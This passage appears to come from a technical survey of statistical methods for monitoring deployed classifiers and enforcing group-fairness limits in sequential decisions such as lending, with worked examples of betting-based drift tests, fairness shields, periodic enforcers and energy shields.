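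If 40% of decisions are wrong, ten decisions multiply the money by about 1.6⁴ × 0.8⁶ = 1.72, and the alarm comes after roughly 55 decisions. In the lender's month, with 24 wrong decisions out of 100, the euro would shrink to about a third of a cent. Bets this large also lose money over time at a true error rate of 30%, even though that rate breaks the limit. Smaller bets, with factors of 1.2 and 14/15, would gain money at that rate but would need about 470 decisions to reach 20 euros. Practical monitors therefore adjust their bets as they go, using only past data so that each bet remains fair.

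Podkopaev and Ramdas applied this kind of sequential testing to monitoring deployed models. They test whether a model's error rate in use exceeds its rate on test data by more than a chosen tolerance. Their procedure computes an upper bound on the original error rate from labelled test data, then updates a lower bound on the current rate as outcomes arrive. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. The most sensitive bounds in their simulations came from betting against each possible value of the error rate and keeping the values that the bets had not yet ruled out. These bounds require a constant error rate, so for drifting data they use a different bound on the average error rate so far.

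The test doesn't raise an alarm for harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, fed it distorted versions and set the tolerance at 10 percentage points. Only one of the distortions, shifting the digit within the image, consistently caused an alarm, although it looked like the mildest to a person.

An average over the whole past reacts slowly to a sudden change. If a lender makes 10,000 decisions with 20% errors and its error rate then jumps to 40%, the running average takes another 3,333 decisions to reach 25%. A monitor can react faster by starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of them does, but this weakens the guarantee against false alarms. If each test has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, false alarms will still eventually occur, and the average wait for the first one is guaranteed only to be at least 20 steps.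 *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that for its version of such a detector, the expected delay is shorter when the increase in loss is larger.

Recent work extends betting to other claims. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test whether a robot's learned danger score rises on average, which it should not do if the robot is safe. Each rise in the score increases the monitor's money. Combined with a preset intervention, the monitor reduced unsafe runs of a robot controlled by a vision-language model and added 0.43 milliseconds per step. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) covers models that give only linear constraints on probabilities. It proves that for every monitor with a valid false-alarm guarantee, some betting monitor raises its first alarm at least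 as early.

An alarm doesn't show what went wrong. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) addresses this for models that predict which mortgages borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, so the model's predictions are too low even if it still ranks borrowers correctly. If two loans have odds of early repayment of 0.03 and 0.01, and exactly one is repaid early, the probability that it is the first is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.01), or 75%. This probability stays the same if falling rates triple both odds. Xu therefore takes the monthly number of early repayments as given and bets only on which loans are repaid early.

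Xu ran the monitor on American mortgages from January 2016 to August 2025, using one model retrained every year and another frozen in 2015. A separate test of the number of repayments raised an alarm for both models in January 2018. The main test for a weaker link between scores and repayments never raised one for either model, though a more sensitive test signalled a weakening for the frozen model in April 2018. For the retrained model, about 70% of the month-to-month variance in a standard accuracy measure would have arisen even if the link had not changed (with a wide 95% interval of 48% to 100%). A team that reacted to every dip in that measure would mostly be reacting to noise and changes in the mix of loans.

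### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Error rates and the equal opportunity gap depend on who would have repaid, which the lender doesn't know when it decides. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test can process batches of outcomes that arrive late. Its false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the alarm is delayed (a later section covers the consequences of this delay).

The outcomes that arrive first may be unrepresentative. A borrower can default within months, but repaying a five-year loan takes five years. If 10 of 100 borrowers have defaulted after a year and nobody has finished repaying, the default rate among known outcomes is 100%. The usual solution is to judge every loan at the same age, such as by whether the borrower defaulted within 12 months. The lender then has to wait a year for each loan's result, and doesn't count later defaults.

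A system can also predict the missing outcomes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines true labels with synthetic ones. In the basic version, a second model predicts which decisions were wrong, and a labelled sample corrects its bias. If the model predicts a 20% error rate both overall and in a random labelled sample whose true rate is 23%, the corrected estimate is 23%. The correction is reliable only if the sample represents all the cases. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) reviews other monitors that use no new labels and rely on a learned stand-in for the error. These monitors can fail if the stand-in stops tracking the true error.

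Refused applicants are a harder case, because waiting doesn't reveal whether they would have repaid. In the lender's month, 28 of the 30 people it accepted from group A repaid, and anywhere from none to all of the 30 it refused might have repaid too. The acceptance rate among qualified applicants from A is therefore somewhere between 28/58 (48%) and 100%. For B it is between 12/38 (32%) and 100%. The equal opportunity gap could be anything from 52 points in B's favour to 68 points in A's, although its true value is 10 points in A's favour. The lender also made between 4 and 60 wrong decisions, so it can't tell whether it stayed within its limit of 25.

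Narrowing these ranges requires more data or stronger assumptions. The most reliable method is to accept some applicants at random. Suppose the lender grants loans to a random tenth of the people it would otherwise refuse. Over a year of such months, it would lend to about 67 of 672 people. If 24 of them repay and 43 default, the lender can estimate that about 240 of the 672 would have repaid. The margin of error on the share who would repay is about 12 percentage points. The method assumes only that the selection is random, but it isn't acceptable everywhere, since a court, for example, can't release dangerous defendants at random to measure its error rate.

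A cheaper option is to train a model on accepted applicants and use it to predict whether refused applicants would have repaid. This assumes that people with the same recorded data are equally likely to repay whether or not the lender accepted them. The assumption fails if a loan officer refused someone for a reason that wasn't recorded. The method also gives no basis for predictions about people whose scores are so low that the lender has never accepted anyone like them.

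If the lender assigns applicants to loan officers at random, it can compare the officers' results to estimate how many of some refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose that out of every 100 applicants, a strict officer accepts 40, of whom 36 repay, and a lenient one accepts 60, of whom 48 repay. If the lenient officer would accept everyone the strict one accepts, then 12 of the 20 additional borrowers repay. This gives a repayment rate for 20 of the 60 applicants the strict officer refused, but not for the other 40.

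The methods covered later that adjust a decision threshold after each observed error have the same limitation if they use only the errors observed among accepted applicants.

### When group membership is unknown

A lender might not know which group an applicant belongs to, because the law forbids asking or the applicant declines to answer. Analysts then often infer the group from other information. In the United States, a common method estimates a person's race from their surname and the racial makeup of their neighbourhood.

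Suppose groups A and B are equally large and live in two equally large neighbourhoods, North and South. North is 80% A and South is 80% B. The lender accepts 47% of applicants from North and 38% from South. If a monitor treats everyone in North as A and everyone in South as B, it reports a gap of 9 points, within the 10-point limit.

The true gap depends on how the lender made its decisions. If it accepted 50% of A and 35% of B in both neighbourhoods, the neighbourhoods' acceptance rates would match the observed 47% and 38%, and the true gap would be 15 points. If it looked only at neighbourhoods, the acceptance rate would be 0.8 × 47% + 0.2 × 38% = 45.2% for A and 39.8% for B, a gap of 5.4 points. A monitor that weights each applicant by the probability of belonging to each group also reports 5.4 points, because its calculation treats people from the same neighbourhood as equally likely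 to be accepted, whatever their group. Without any assumption about how the lender decides, the same data are consistent with any gap from 31 points in B's favour to 49 points in A's.

To resolve this, the lender could ask a random sample of applicants for their group, where the law allows it, and estimate the gap from their answers. The estimate will be biased if people from one group are less willing to answer, or if those who answer had different results from those who don't. Alternatively, a third party could hold the group data and report only the totals. Henzinger and colleagues suggest using such a third party with their monitors, which don't need access to the lender's model.

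An enforcer needs more information than a monitor because it has to act on a particular applicant, and totals from a third party don't show which group that applicant belongs to. If the enforcer in this example infers group from neighbourhood, one in five of the people it takes for members of B belongs to A, so some of the extra acceptances meant to raise B's rate would raise A's instead.

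## How can a group-fairness target be guaranteed by a deadline?

The lender's software judges each applicant on the application alone, but whether accepting the next applicant widens or narrows the gap between groups depends on earlier decisions. Alamdari and colleagues argue that fairness over a sequence typically depends on history in this way. Most methods for planning a series of decisions assume that the current state contains everything relevant to the next choice. This assumption fails for fairness because the same applicant can arrive after two different histories, and the fair decision may differ between them. Alamdari and colleagues therefore add a memory to the state, such as the number of loans each group has received.

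They also prove that a finite memory is enough exactly when the quantity to be remembered has finitely many possible values and a machine with finitely many states can work out each of them from the history. A count of loans over an endless run doesn't qualify because it can grow without limit. A deadline limits the count, which can't exceed 100 after 100 decisions. For systems that run much longer, *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes a memory in which older decisions count for less. If each decision's weight shrinks by 10% at every step, the total can never exceed 10, however long the run.

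Alamdari and colleagues use this memory in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, in this case a fairness score. Their method, FairQCM, learns more from each trial by also calculating what the score would have been if the memory had held other counts. This works because the counts affect only the score, not which customers or applicants turn up.

The researchers tested FairQCM in two small simulations, with 10 runs per method. In the first, a shop bakes 100 doughnuts one at a time and gives each to one of five customers, who are each at the counter 80% of the time. The score rewards equal shares, and a doughnut given to an absent customer is wasted. In the second, a bank makes 40 loans to four people, two from each of two groups, and has to earn a 10% profit. One group starts with a 50% chance of repaying and the other with 90%, and the score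 falls as the difference in loans between the groups grows. In both simulations, FairQCM scored higher than learners with other kinds of memory, including a neural network that learned its own summary of the past. All the learners in the lending simulation met the profit target.

Every learner in these comparisons had some form of memory, so the results are better evidence for the extra training cases than for memory itself. Because the method optimises an average score, an unlucky month can still end with a wide gap.

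### A hard limit at the lowest expected cost

The finite-horizon shield in Cano and colleagues' *Fairness Shields* guarantees that the gap is within its limit at the deadline in every run. The shield needs each applicant's group, the software's recommendation and the cost of changing it. It also needs a forecast of the probability of each combination of these three inputs.

The designer sets a deadline of T decisions and a limit κ on the gap. Among all enforcers that guarantee a gap of at most κ at the deadline, the method finds one with the lowest expected total cost.

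The calculation runs backwards from the deadline. Let v(τ) be the lowest expected cost still to come after the trace τ. At the deadline,

v(τ) = 0 if the gap is at most κ, and v(τ) = ∞ otherwise.

Before the deadline, the next applicant belongs to group g, has recommendation r and would cost c to change. If θ(g, r, c) is the forecast probability of that combination, then

v(τ) = Σ θ(g, r, c) × min{ v(τ followed by r), c + v(τ followed by the opposite of r) }

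where the sum covers all combinations. When an actual applicant arrives, the enforcer compares the two terms in the braces and picks the smaller one.

The infinite value enforces the limit because it spreads backwards to every trace from which the enforcer might fail. In the earlier example, the lender has accepted about half of 99 applicants from A, and the last applicant is from B. Neither answer can meet the limit, so both terms are infinite. The average is infinite even if such an applicant has only a one in a million chance of appearing, so the enforcer avoids this position.

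### A case worked by hand

Suppose the lender has to accept exactly two of the next four applicants. The software recommends acceptance or rejection with equal probability, and each change costs 1. The value depends only on how many decisions the lender has made and how many were acceptances:

| Decisions made | 0 accepted | 1 accepted | 2 accepted | 3 accepted | 4 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
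| 4 | ∞ | ∞ | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 3 | ∞ | 0.5 | 0.5 | ∞ | |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | | |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | | | |
| 0 | 0.75 | | | | |

With one acceptance after three decisions, the enforcer has to accept the fourth applicant. The software recommends rejection half the time, so the expected number of overrides is 0.5. With two acceptances after two decisions, the enforcer has to reject both remaining applicants, and the expected number of overrides is 1. With one acceptance after two decisions, the expected number of overrides on the fourth applicant is 0.5 whether the third is accepted or rejected, so the enforcer follows the software's recommendation for the third.

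In the row for one decision, suppose the first applicant was accepted. If the software recommends accepting the second applicant too, keeping the recommendation gives a value of 1 and changing it gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the enforcer keeps it. If the software recommends rejection, keeping it gives 0.5. The value after an acceptance is the average of 1 and 0.5, which is 0.75. The value after an initial rejection is also 0.75, so the expected minimum number of changes for the whole sequence is 0.75.

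In this example the enforcer does nothing until only one way of meeting the target remains, and then it dictates every answer. Cano and colleagues later criticised such enforcers in *Energy Shields for Fairness* for switching abruptly between no intervention and full control. (Whether waiting is wasteful is the subject of a later section.)

The enforcer may change a recommendation before it has to if some changes cost more than others. Suppose that half the recommendations are borderline and cost 0.2 to change, and the other half cost 1, so the average is 0.6. The lender has accepted the first applicant, and the software makes a borderline recommendation to accept the second. If the enforcer keeps that recommendation, it must reject the last two applicants, at an expected cost of 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. If it changes the recommendation, the cost is 0.2 now and an expected 0.3 later, for a total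 of 0.5, so it rejects the second applicant.

### Counts instead of traces

Computing the recursion directly requires a value for every possible trace. With two groups and two possible answers, 100 decisions can form 4¹⁰⁰ traces, or about 10⁶⁰. But a few counts determine the gap, so traces with the same counts have the same value and can share one table entry.

For the demographic parity gap, the enforcer needs only four counters, which track the number of applicants seen and the number accepted in each group. Over 100 decisions, these counters can take about 4.6 million combinations of values. With p counters and a deadline of T decisions, the table has at most about Tᵖ entries, so its size grows polynomially with the deadline instead of exponentially. Cano and colleagues computed the table for 100 decisions in about one second, using 30 megabytes of memory. After that, the enforcer only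 has to look up the answer for each applicant.

The equal opportunity gap needs six counters. Four count the qualified applicants seen and accepted in each group. The fifth counts unqualified applicants, which is necessary to calculate how many decisions remain, and the sixth tracks a decision whose true outcome is still unknown. For 75 decisions, the computation took 1.5 seconds but used 1.3 gigabytes of memory. Doubling the deadline can multiply the size of the table by 2⁶, or 64, so this method suits batches of hundreds of decisions better than batches of thousands.

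### What the guarantee cost in accuracy

In the experiments described earlier, the classifiers never broke their limits with this enforcer. Without it, they broke them in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity. Since the recursion guarantees that the limits hold, the experiments are mainly useful for measuring how much the enforcer reduces accuracy.

Cano and colleagues write that this loss is small in most cases, and their results for demographic parity support this. With a 10-point limit, the loss was below 4% in 30 of the 35 combinations of data, group and training method. The other five all came from the bank marketing data, with losses of 6.5% to 8.7%. One of the two age groups in that data makes up only 2.6% of the people, so a batch of 100 contains two or three of them on average. If there are two, their acceptance rate can only be 0, 50 or 100%, and the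 enforcer may have to change several decisions to bring the other group's rate close to one of these. Training a classifier for fairness beforehand reduced the loss only slightly, from a median of 1.8% across the datasets to between 1.0% and 1.6%.

For equal opportunity, the loss was small only on the bank marketing data. It was 8% to 12% on the income data, 16% to 20% on the reoffending data, and 52% to 60% in two rows of the table that apparently come from the German credit data.

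*Fairness Shields* defines the loss as a difference in accuracy, but the figures make more sense as shares of the original accuracy. On the German credit data with gender as the group, the classifier trained without a fairness aim was 75.5% accurate and its loss was 54.4%. Subtracting 54.4 points would leave an accuracy of 21%, which is worse than rejecting everyone (30%) or accepting everyone (70%). If the loss is instead 54.4% of the original accuracy, about 34% remains. The same calculation for this classifier on the other datasets gives a striking pattern:

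| Data and group | Accuracy without enforcer | Loss | Accuracy left | Accuracy of rejecting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, gender | 85.2% | 11.7% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| Bank marketing, age | 91.3% | 3.0% | 88.6% | 88.7% |
| Reoffending, race | 64.8% | 18.9% | 52.5% | 54.5% |
| German credit, gender | 75.5% | 54.4% | 34.4% | 30.0% |

With a 10-point limit, the enforced decisions were about as accurate as rejecting everyone. This suggests that the enforcer often met the equal opportunity limit by rejecting nearly everyone, including most qualified people in both groups. The small remaining gaps also suggest this. Over all the limits tested, the median gap with the enforcer was about a fifth of the limit, and in at least a quarter of runs the gap was close to zero. The accuracy loss on the German credit data seems large only because most people in that dataset are good borrowers. On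 the bank marketing data, where 89% of people are in the negative class, rejecting everyone hardly affects accuracy, so the small loss there doesn't show that the decisions were good.

Loosening the limit to 20 points reduced the loss on the German credit data, with gender as the group, to between 25% and 27%. A lender using this enforcer for equal opportunity would still need to check how many people it accepts, as well as the gap and the accuracy.

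### When the forecast is wrong

The enforcers in these experiments used a crude forecast. It included each group's share of the population, but assumed that the classifier was equally likely to recommend acceptance or rejection for anyone, and that every change carried the same penalty. The first assumption is probably far from true for the bank marketing data, where only 11% of people belong to the positive class.

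According to Cano and colleagues, a wrong forecast can raise the cost but doesn't affect the guarantee. In the four-decision example with varying costs, the lender has accepted the first applicant and the software makes a borderline recommendation to accept the second. The enforcer changes this to a rejection because it expects the software to recommend acceptance half the time. Suppose the software recommends acceptance only 10% of the time. Keeping the second acceptance would have led to an expected cost of 2 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.12, since the software would probably have rejected the last two applicants. Instead, the enforcer incurs a cost of 0.2 immediately and will probably have to force an acceptance at the end, for an expected total of 0.69. The lender accepts exactly two applicants in either case.

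The guarantee holds only if the forecast gives some probability to every event that could affect whether the limit is met. If the forecast gives no probability to anyone from group B applying, the enforcer calculates that the gap will stay at 0, its value by convention when a group has no applicants, and doesn't intervene. A late applicant from B could then make the limit impossible to meet. A forecast that gets the size of group B wrong but still gives its members some probability of applying doesn't cause this problem.

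The method also assumes that the forecast stays the same throughout the run, but a lender's decisions may affect who applies next. Cano and colleagues explain in *Algorithmic Fairness* that the recursion could use probabilities that depend on the history. The computation would stay efficient if a fixed set of counters could track how those probabilities change.

All of this concerns a single deadline. Meeting the limit at the end of every month takes additional methods, which the next section covers.

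### Intervening only when failure becomes likely

An enforcer can intervene less if the lender accepts a small risk of missing the target. Cano and colleagues describe an enforcer that tracks the probability of meeting the target without intervention. It does nothing while this probability is at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk. When the probability falls below that level, the enforcer sets the next decision to whichever answer leaves the higher probability.

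Suppose the lender wants an acceptance rate between 40% and 60% after 100 decisions, the software accepts each applicant with probability one half, and δ is 10%. After 80 decisions, the lender has accepted 33 applicants, so it needs at least 7 more acceptances from the last 20. The chance of that is about 94%, so the enforcer does nothing. If the lender had accepted only 32, it would need 8 more, and the chance would be 87%. The enforcer would then make sure the next applicant is accepted, which would raise the chance to 92%, and the software would take over again.

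In the main text of the paper, the enforcer reverses the proposed decision when the chance of meeting the target is too low. This would lower the chance further if the software was already proposing the helpful answer. The version that Cano and colleagues prove correct chooses the better answer instead. Working backwards from the deadline, they show that this enforcer meets the target with probability at least 1 − δ whenever the target is reachable at the start.

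This enforcer doesn't take cost into account, and it can intervene more than the optimal one when the target is narrow. In the example that requires exactly two acceptances out of four, the chance of success without help is 6/16, or 37.5%, so with δ at 10% the enforcer takes control from the start. It makes one change on average, even if it keeps the software's recommendation whenever both answers leave the same chance of success. The optimal enforcer also always succeeds, with an average of 0.75 changes.

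A wrong forecast is also more serious here, because it can undermine the guarantee. Suppose one decision remains and the lender needs an acceptance to meet its target. If the forecast is that the software accepts 95% of applicants, the enforcer won't intervene. If the true figure is 50%, the lender has a 50% chance of missing its target. The proof covers only a single rate with a known acceptance probability, not the gap between two groups.

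Ideally, an enforcer would have the lowest expected cost among all those that succeed with probability 1 − δ. Cano and colleagues note that their recursion can't compute this directly, and that a naive extension would take exponential time. Replacing the infinite value at the deadline with a finite penalty for missing the target gives part of the benefit. In the four-decision example, a penalty of 1.4 makes the enforcer stop intervening if the software recommends the same answer for the first three applicants, because meeting the target would then cost more than the penalty, with 1 for changing the third answer and an expected 0.5 for the fourth. This enforcer misses the target a quarter of the time, but the expected number of changes falls from 0.75 to 0.375, the lowest possible for any enforcer that succeeds at least 75% of the time. The designer would have to try different penalties to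 find one with an acceptable failure rate.

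## How can fairness be kept period after period and in the long run?

An enforcer that meets its target every month can still produce an unfair total. Suppose a lender's decisions over two months look like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 81 of 90 accepted (90%) | 9 of 10 accepted (90%) |
| Second month | 1 of 10 accepted (10%) | 9 of 90 accepted (10%) |
| Both months | 82 of 100 accepted (82%) | 18 of 100 accepted (18%) |

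The gap between the groups is zero in each month but 64 points over both months combined, because the lender was generous when most applicants came from A and strict when most came from B. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It can happen without bad intent, since the lender may have run short of money in the same month that an advertising campaign reached more people from B.

Even with less extreme numbers, the combined gap can exceed a limit that each period meets. In *Fairness Shields*, Cano and colleagues construct cases in which the two groups are almost the same size. For a 10-point limit, they use two periods of nine applicants each. In the first, the lender accepts 3 of 5 from A and 2 of 4 from B, and in the second, 2 of 4 from A and 2 of 5 from B. The gap is exactly 10 points in each period, but over both periods the lender accepts 5 of 9 from A and 4 of 9 from B,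 a gap of about 11 points.

The reverse also happens, as in the earlier vaccine example, where equal totals after four months hid two very unequal halves.

The lender therefore has to choose between judging each month and judging the running total. Cano and colleagues choose the total, so the gap over all decisions since the start has to be within the limit at the end of every period. *Towards Responsible AI* compares the ends of periods to examination dates. The running gap may exceed the limit between these dates, and the gap within a single period may also exceed it.

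### Three periodic enforcers

Ideally, an enforcer would pass every examination and keep the expected cost of the most expensive period as low as possible. Cano and colleagues leave open whether such an enforcer always exists. They instead offer three methods whose guarantees depend on who applies. The methods cover measures defined as the difference between two ratios of counts, such as the demographic parity gap and the equal opportunity gap, but not the disparate impact ratio.

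The simplest method, the static enforcer, computes an enforcer for one period with the backward recursion described earlier and restarts it from zero each period. *Towards Responsible AI* proves that this works if each group's number of applicants stays the same from period to period. *Fairness Shields* had also required the two groups to be equally large. With constant numbers, the total gap is the average of the monthly gaps. If A is ahead by 10 points in one month, behind by 4 in the next and ahead by 6 in the third, the total gap is 4 points. If every monthly gap is within the limit, the total gap is too. But a real lender almost never gets, for example, exactly 60 applicants from A and 40 from B every month.

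Another option is to keep each group's monthly acceptance rate within a fixed range, such as 45% to 55%. A group's total rate is a weighted average of its monthly rates, so it also stays in the range, however much the number of applicants varies. Any two rates in this range differ by at most 10 percentage points. This bounded-rate enforcer would have ruled out both the 90% and the 10% rates in the opening example.

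Its guarantee requires at least ten applicants from each group in every period, because a smaller group may have no possible rate within the range. If a group makes up 10% of applicants, a period of 50 decisions includes at least ten of its members only about 2% of the time. The range is also stricter than the requirement it is meant to enforce. If the software accepts 70% of both groups in a month, there is no gap between them, but the enforcer still has to refuse enough people to bring both rates down to 55%.

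At the start of each period, the dynamic enforcer repeats the backward recursion, starting from the counts so far and limiting the total gap. In the opening example, it would begin the second month with 81 of 90 people accepted from A and 9 of 10 from B. To end the month with a total gap of at most 10 points, it would have to change at least 54 of that month's 100 decisions, mostly by accepting people from B whom the software had refused.

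This method can also fail when a group is small. Suppose the limit is 5 points and the lender has so far accepted 1 of 2 applicants from A and 49 of 98 from B. In the next period of 100, the first 99 applicants all come from B. If the last one does too, A's rate stays at 50%, so B's has to be between 45% and 55%. If the last one comes from A, A's rate becomes 33% or 67%, and B's has to be within 5 points of one of these. No rate for B is suitable in both cases. (Cano and colleagues give this example with a 10-point limit, but then holding B's rate at 42% would work, since that is within 10 points of both 50% and 33%.)

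Cano and colleagues prove that the dynamic enforcer can succeed if

1/n_A + 1/n_B ≤ κ + g

where n_A and n_B are the groups' total numbers of applicants by the end of the coming period, κ is the limit and g is the gap so far. To see why, imagine an enforcer that tries to keep each group's rate where it was. Because it can only accept whole people, the rates can slip by up to 1/n_A and 1/n_B. It can round its decisions so that both slips narrow the existing gap, and the only danger is that they overshoot and open a gap larger than κ in the other direction. The condition rules this out.

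When the condition fails, the dynamic enforcer, like the bounded-rate one, drops the fairness requirement for that period and stops intervening.

### How often the periodic enforcers succeeded

Cano and colleagues tested the three methods on classifiers trained only for accuracy, using the same four datasets as before. Each run had ten periods of 50 decisions, and they simulated 20 runs per configuration:

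| Enforcer | Measure | Condition held | Limit met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Demographic parity | 0% | 95.7% |
| Static | Equal opportunity | 0% | 100% |
| Bounded-rate | Demographic parity | 43.8% | 83.1% |
| Bounded-rate | Equal opportunity | 4.1% | 56.4% |
| Dynamic | Demographic parity | 100% | 100% |
| Dynamic | Equal opportunity | 49.8% | 100% |

The static enforcer did well even though its condition never held. But the simulations drew applicants from fixed datasets, so each group's share varied only by chance. The experiments didn't test what the opening example requires, which is that the mix of applicants and the acceptance rate change together. A lender whose mix of applicants changes with the season should expect more failures.

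The static enforcer's perfect result for equal opportunity again seems to come from rejecting nearly everyone. On the German credit data, with gender as the group and a 10-point limit, only about 29% of decisions were still correct, roughly as many as if the lender had rejected everyone.

The figure of 100% for the dynamic enforcer's condition is hard to reconcile with the formula. In the bank marketing data, two periods of 50 contain on average only 2.6 people from the smaller age group, which would make 1/n_A 0.38. If the previous examination went well, the right-hand side can't exceed twice the limit, or 0.1 for a limit of 5 points. The table may therefore record something weaker, such as whether a suitable enforcer existed in the cases that arose. The other column doesn't depend on this, and it shows that the dynamic enforcer met the limit in every run.

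The dynamic enforcer also reduced accuracy the least. For demographic parity with a 10-point limit, its accuracy losses were between 0.5% and 2.1%, compared with 2.0% to 8.5% for the static enforcer and 6.0% to 11.9% for the bounded-rate one, and they fell in later periods. The comparison is less informative for equal opportunity because the bounded-rate and dynamic enforcers were often inactive, and an inactive enforcer doesn't reduce accuracy.

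The dynamic enforcer has to recompute its table at the start of each period. Cano and colleagues therefore suggest static enforcers for fast applications such as online advertising, and dynamic ones for banking, where there is time for the computation.

### Random flips that grow more likely

A lender may tolerate a gap of 10 points but prefer one close to zero. The dynamic enforcer minimises cost subject to the limit, so it does not aim for the smaller gap. At a fairness conference in Montreal in June 2026, Cano and colleagues presented an enforcer that targets a wide range for the running average and a narrower one for its long-run value. They call it an energy shield, after the way a ball in a bowl rolls towards the lowest point.

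The simplest version controls one acceptance rate. The software accepts each applicant independently with probability p, and μ is the running average of the final decisions. The designer chooses a *pivot* c and a bowl-shaped curve ζ, which gives the probability of a flip. The curve is zero and flat at the pivot and never falls as μ moves away from it. The rule is:

- If μ is at or below c, keep every acceptance and turn each refusal into an acceptance with probability ζ(μ).
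- If μ is above c, keep every refusal and turn each acceptance into a refusal with probability ζ(μ).

The probability that the next applicant gets an acceptance is therefore

f(μ) = p + (1 − p) × ζ(μ) if μ ≤ c, and f(μ) = p × (1 − ζ(μ)) if μ > c.

Suppose the software accepts 65% of applicants and the lender wants 50%. One suitable curve has its pivot at 40% and the formula ζ(μ) = 23.1 × (μ − 0.4)², capped at 1. It gives these values:

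| Running average μ | Chance of flipping an acceptance | Chance that the next applicant is accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 65% |
| 45% | 6% | 61% |
| 50% | 23% | 50% |
| 55% | 52% | 31% |
| 60% | 92% | 5% |

When the average is 45%, the next applicant has a 61% chance of acceptance, so the average tends to rise. At 55% the chance is 31%, so the average tends to fall. At 50% the chance equals the average, so the average has no tendency to rise or fall. This value is the fixed point μ*, where f(μ*) = μ*. It always lies between p and the pivot, and it is unique because f(μ) never increases as μ rises.

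The enforcer does nothing when the average is at the pivot, so software that accepts 65% pulls the average back up. To hold the average at the 50% target, the lender therefore has to set the pivot below 50% and choose the right height for the curve. In one experiment with a 65% acceptance rate, Cano and colleagues used two curves with a pivot of 40%. By the formula above, the average settles at about 59% with the gentler curve and 45% with the steeper one. Both are within the tolerated range of 40% to 60%, but neither meets the 50% target.

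### The long-run theorem

Cano and colleagues prove that the running average converges to μ* with probability 1 exactly when the curve has the right value at that point:

ζ(μ*) = (μ* − p)/(1 − p) if p < μ*, and ζ(μ*) = (p − μ*)/p otherwise.

In the example, ζ(0.5) = 0.15/0.65, or about 0.23. The software accepts 65 of every 100 applicants, and the enforcer turns 15 of those acceptances (23%) into refusals, leaving 50. In general, the share of decisions changed converges to the distance between p and μ*.

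No enforcer could reach 50% with fewer changes in the long run, because bringing 65 acceptances down to 50 takes at least 15 refusals. But this enforcer picks those 15 people at random from everyone the software accepted, regardless of how confident the software was, so a strong applicant is as likely to be refused a loan as a borderline one. The methods in *Fairness Shields* can treat some changes as worse than others.

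The proof treats changes in the average as a series of ever smaller steps. The decision at time t moves the average by at most 1/t, partly towards μ* and partly at random. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the movement towards μ* can make up for any bad start. The random parts have variances of at most about 1/t², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite, so they can't prevent the average from converging to μ*. The remaining error shrinks almost as fast as 1/√t, the usual rate for an average of independent decisions.

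### How soon is the average in range?

For the short term, Cano and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that the average is outside a tolerated range from L to U at decision t:

P(outside) ≤ exp(−t(μ* − L)²/32) + exp(−t(U − μ*)²/32)

The bound applies once t is at least 4 divided by the smaller of the two margins. If the average settles at 50% and the range is 40% to 60%, both margins are 0.1, so the bound applies from the fortieth decision. After 1,000 decisions it is 2 × exp(−0.3125), or 1.46, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. It first falls below 1 after about 2,200 decisions and reaches 9% after 10,000.

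These numbers reflect the weakness of the bound, not of the enforcer. As calculated earlier, even without an enforcer, a fair coin has less than a one in a billion chance of being outside this range after 1,000 tosses. Cano and colleagues' design procedure therefore computes the probabilities exactly for the early decisions, by working through the possible counts, and uses the bound only for later ones. They also prove that a steeper curve with the same pivot never makes violations more likely, so the procedure can then search for the gentlest curve that meets the requirement. Extending the exact computation improves precision quickly, but the computing time grows with the square of the number of decisions covered.

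A lender may also want to know when the average will enter the range and stay there. Adding up the bounds for all later decisions gives an answer. With margins of 0.1, there is at least a 95% chance that the average stays in the range after about 37,600 decisions. A lender with 100 applicants a month would take about 31 years to make that many decisions.

As stated, the theorem also assumes that the software's acceptance rate p is in the tolerated range. This excludes the lender that most needs an enforcer, as well as some of the paper's experiments, which use the range 40% to 60% with software that accepts 65% or 30%. The proof in the appendix measures distances only from the settling point μ*, so it seems to need only μ* to be in the range. If so, the bound also covers these experiments.

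In the experiment with a 30% acceptance rate, Cano and colleagues compared the energy shield with a periodic enforcer and with a simple one that flips a decision only when the average is about to leave its range. The tolerated range was 40% to 60% after the first 100 decisions, and the long-run target was 49% to 51%. With the two older enforcers set to the wide range, the average stayed near its edge. Set to the narrow range, both intervened much more, and the simple one changed almost as many decisions as it could. The energy shield kept the average in the wide range and moved it gradually towards 50%. It intervened more than the older enforcers did when set to the wide range, but less than they did when set to the narrow one.

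### Two groups

The same idea works for a gap between groups. Now μ is A's running acceptance rate minus B's. If μ is above the pivot, the enforcer flips A's acceptances and B's refusals with probability ζ(μ). If μ is below the pivot, it flips A's refusals and B's acceptances instead. When the software's own gap is d and the lender wants a smaller gap g, ζ(g) must equal (d − g)/(1 + d).

Suppose the software accepts 70% of applicants from A and 40% from B, so d is 0.3, and the lender wants no gap. The flip probability at zero must then be 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. The enforcer lowers A's rate to 70% × 0.77 and raises B's to 40% + 60% × 0.23, both of which are about 54%.

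Unlike the version for a single rate, this one can change far more decisions than necessary. If 80% of applicants come from A, the enforcer changes about 16% of all decisions, and the overall acceptance rate falls from 64% to 54%. The lender could close the gap by accepting 70% of applicants from B, which would change only 6% of decisions. The energy shield doesn't find this solution because it uses the same flip probability for both groups, whatever their sizes. Its design procedure finds the least intrusive curve in a chosen family, which may not give the least intrusive enforcer overall.

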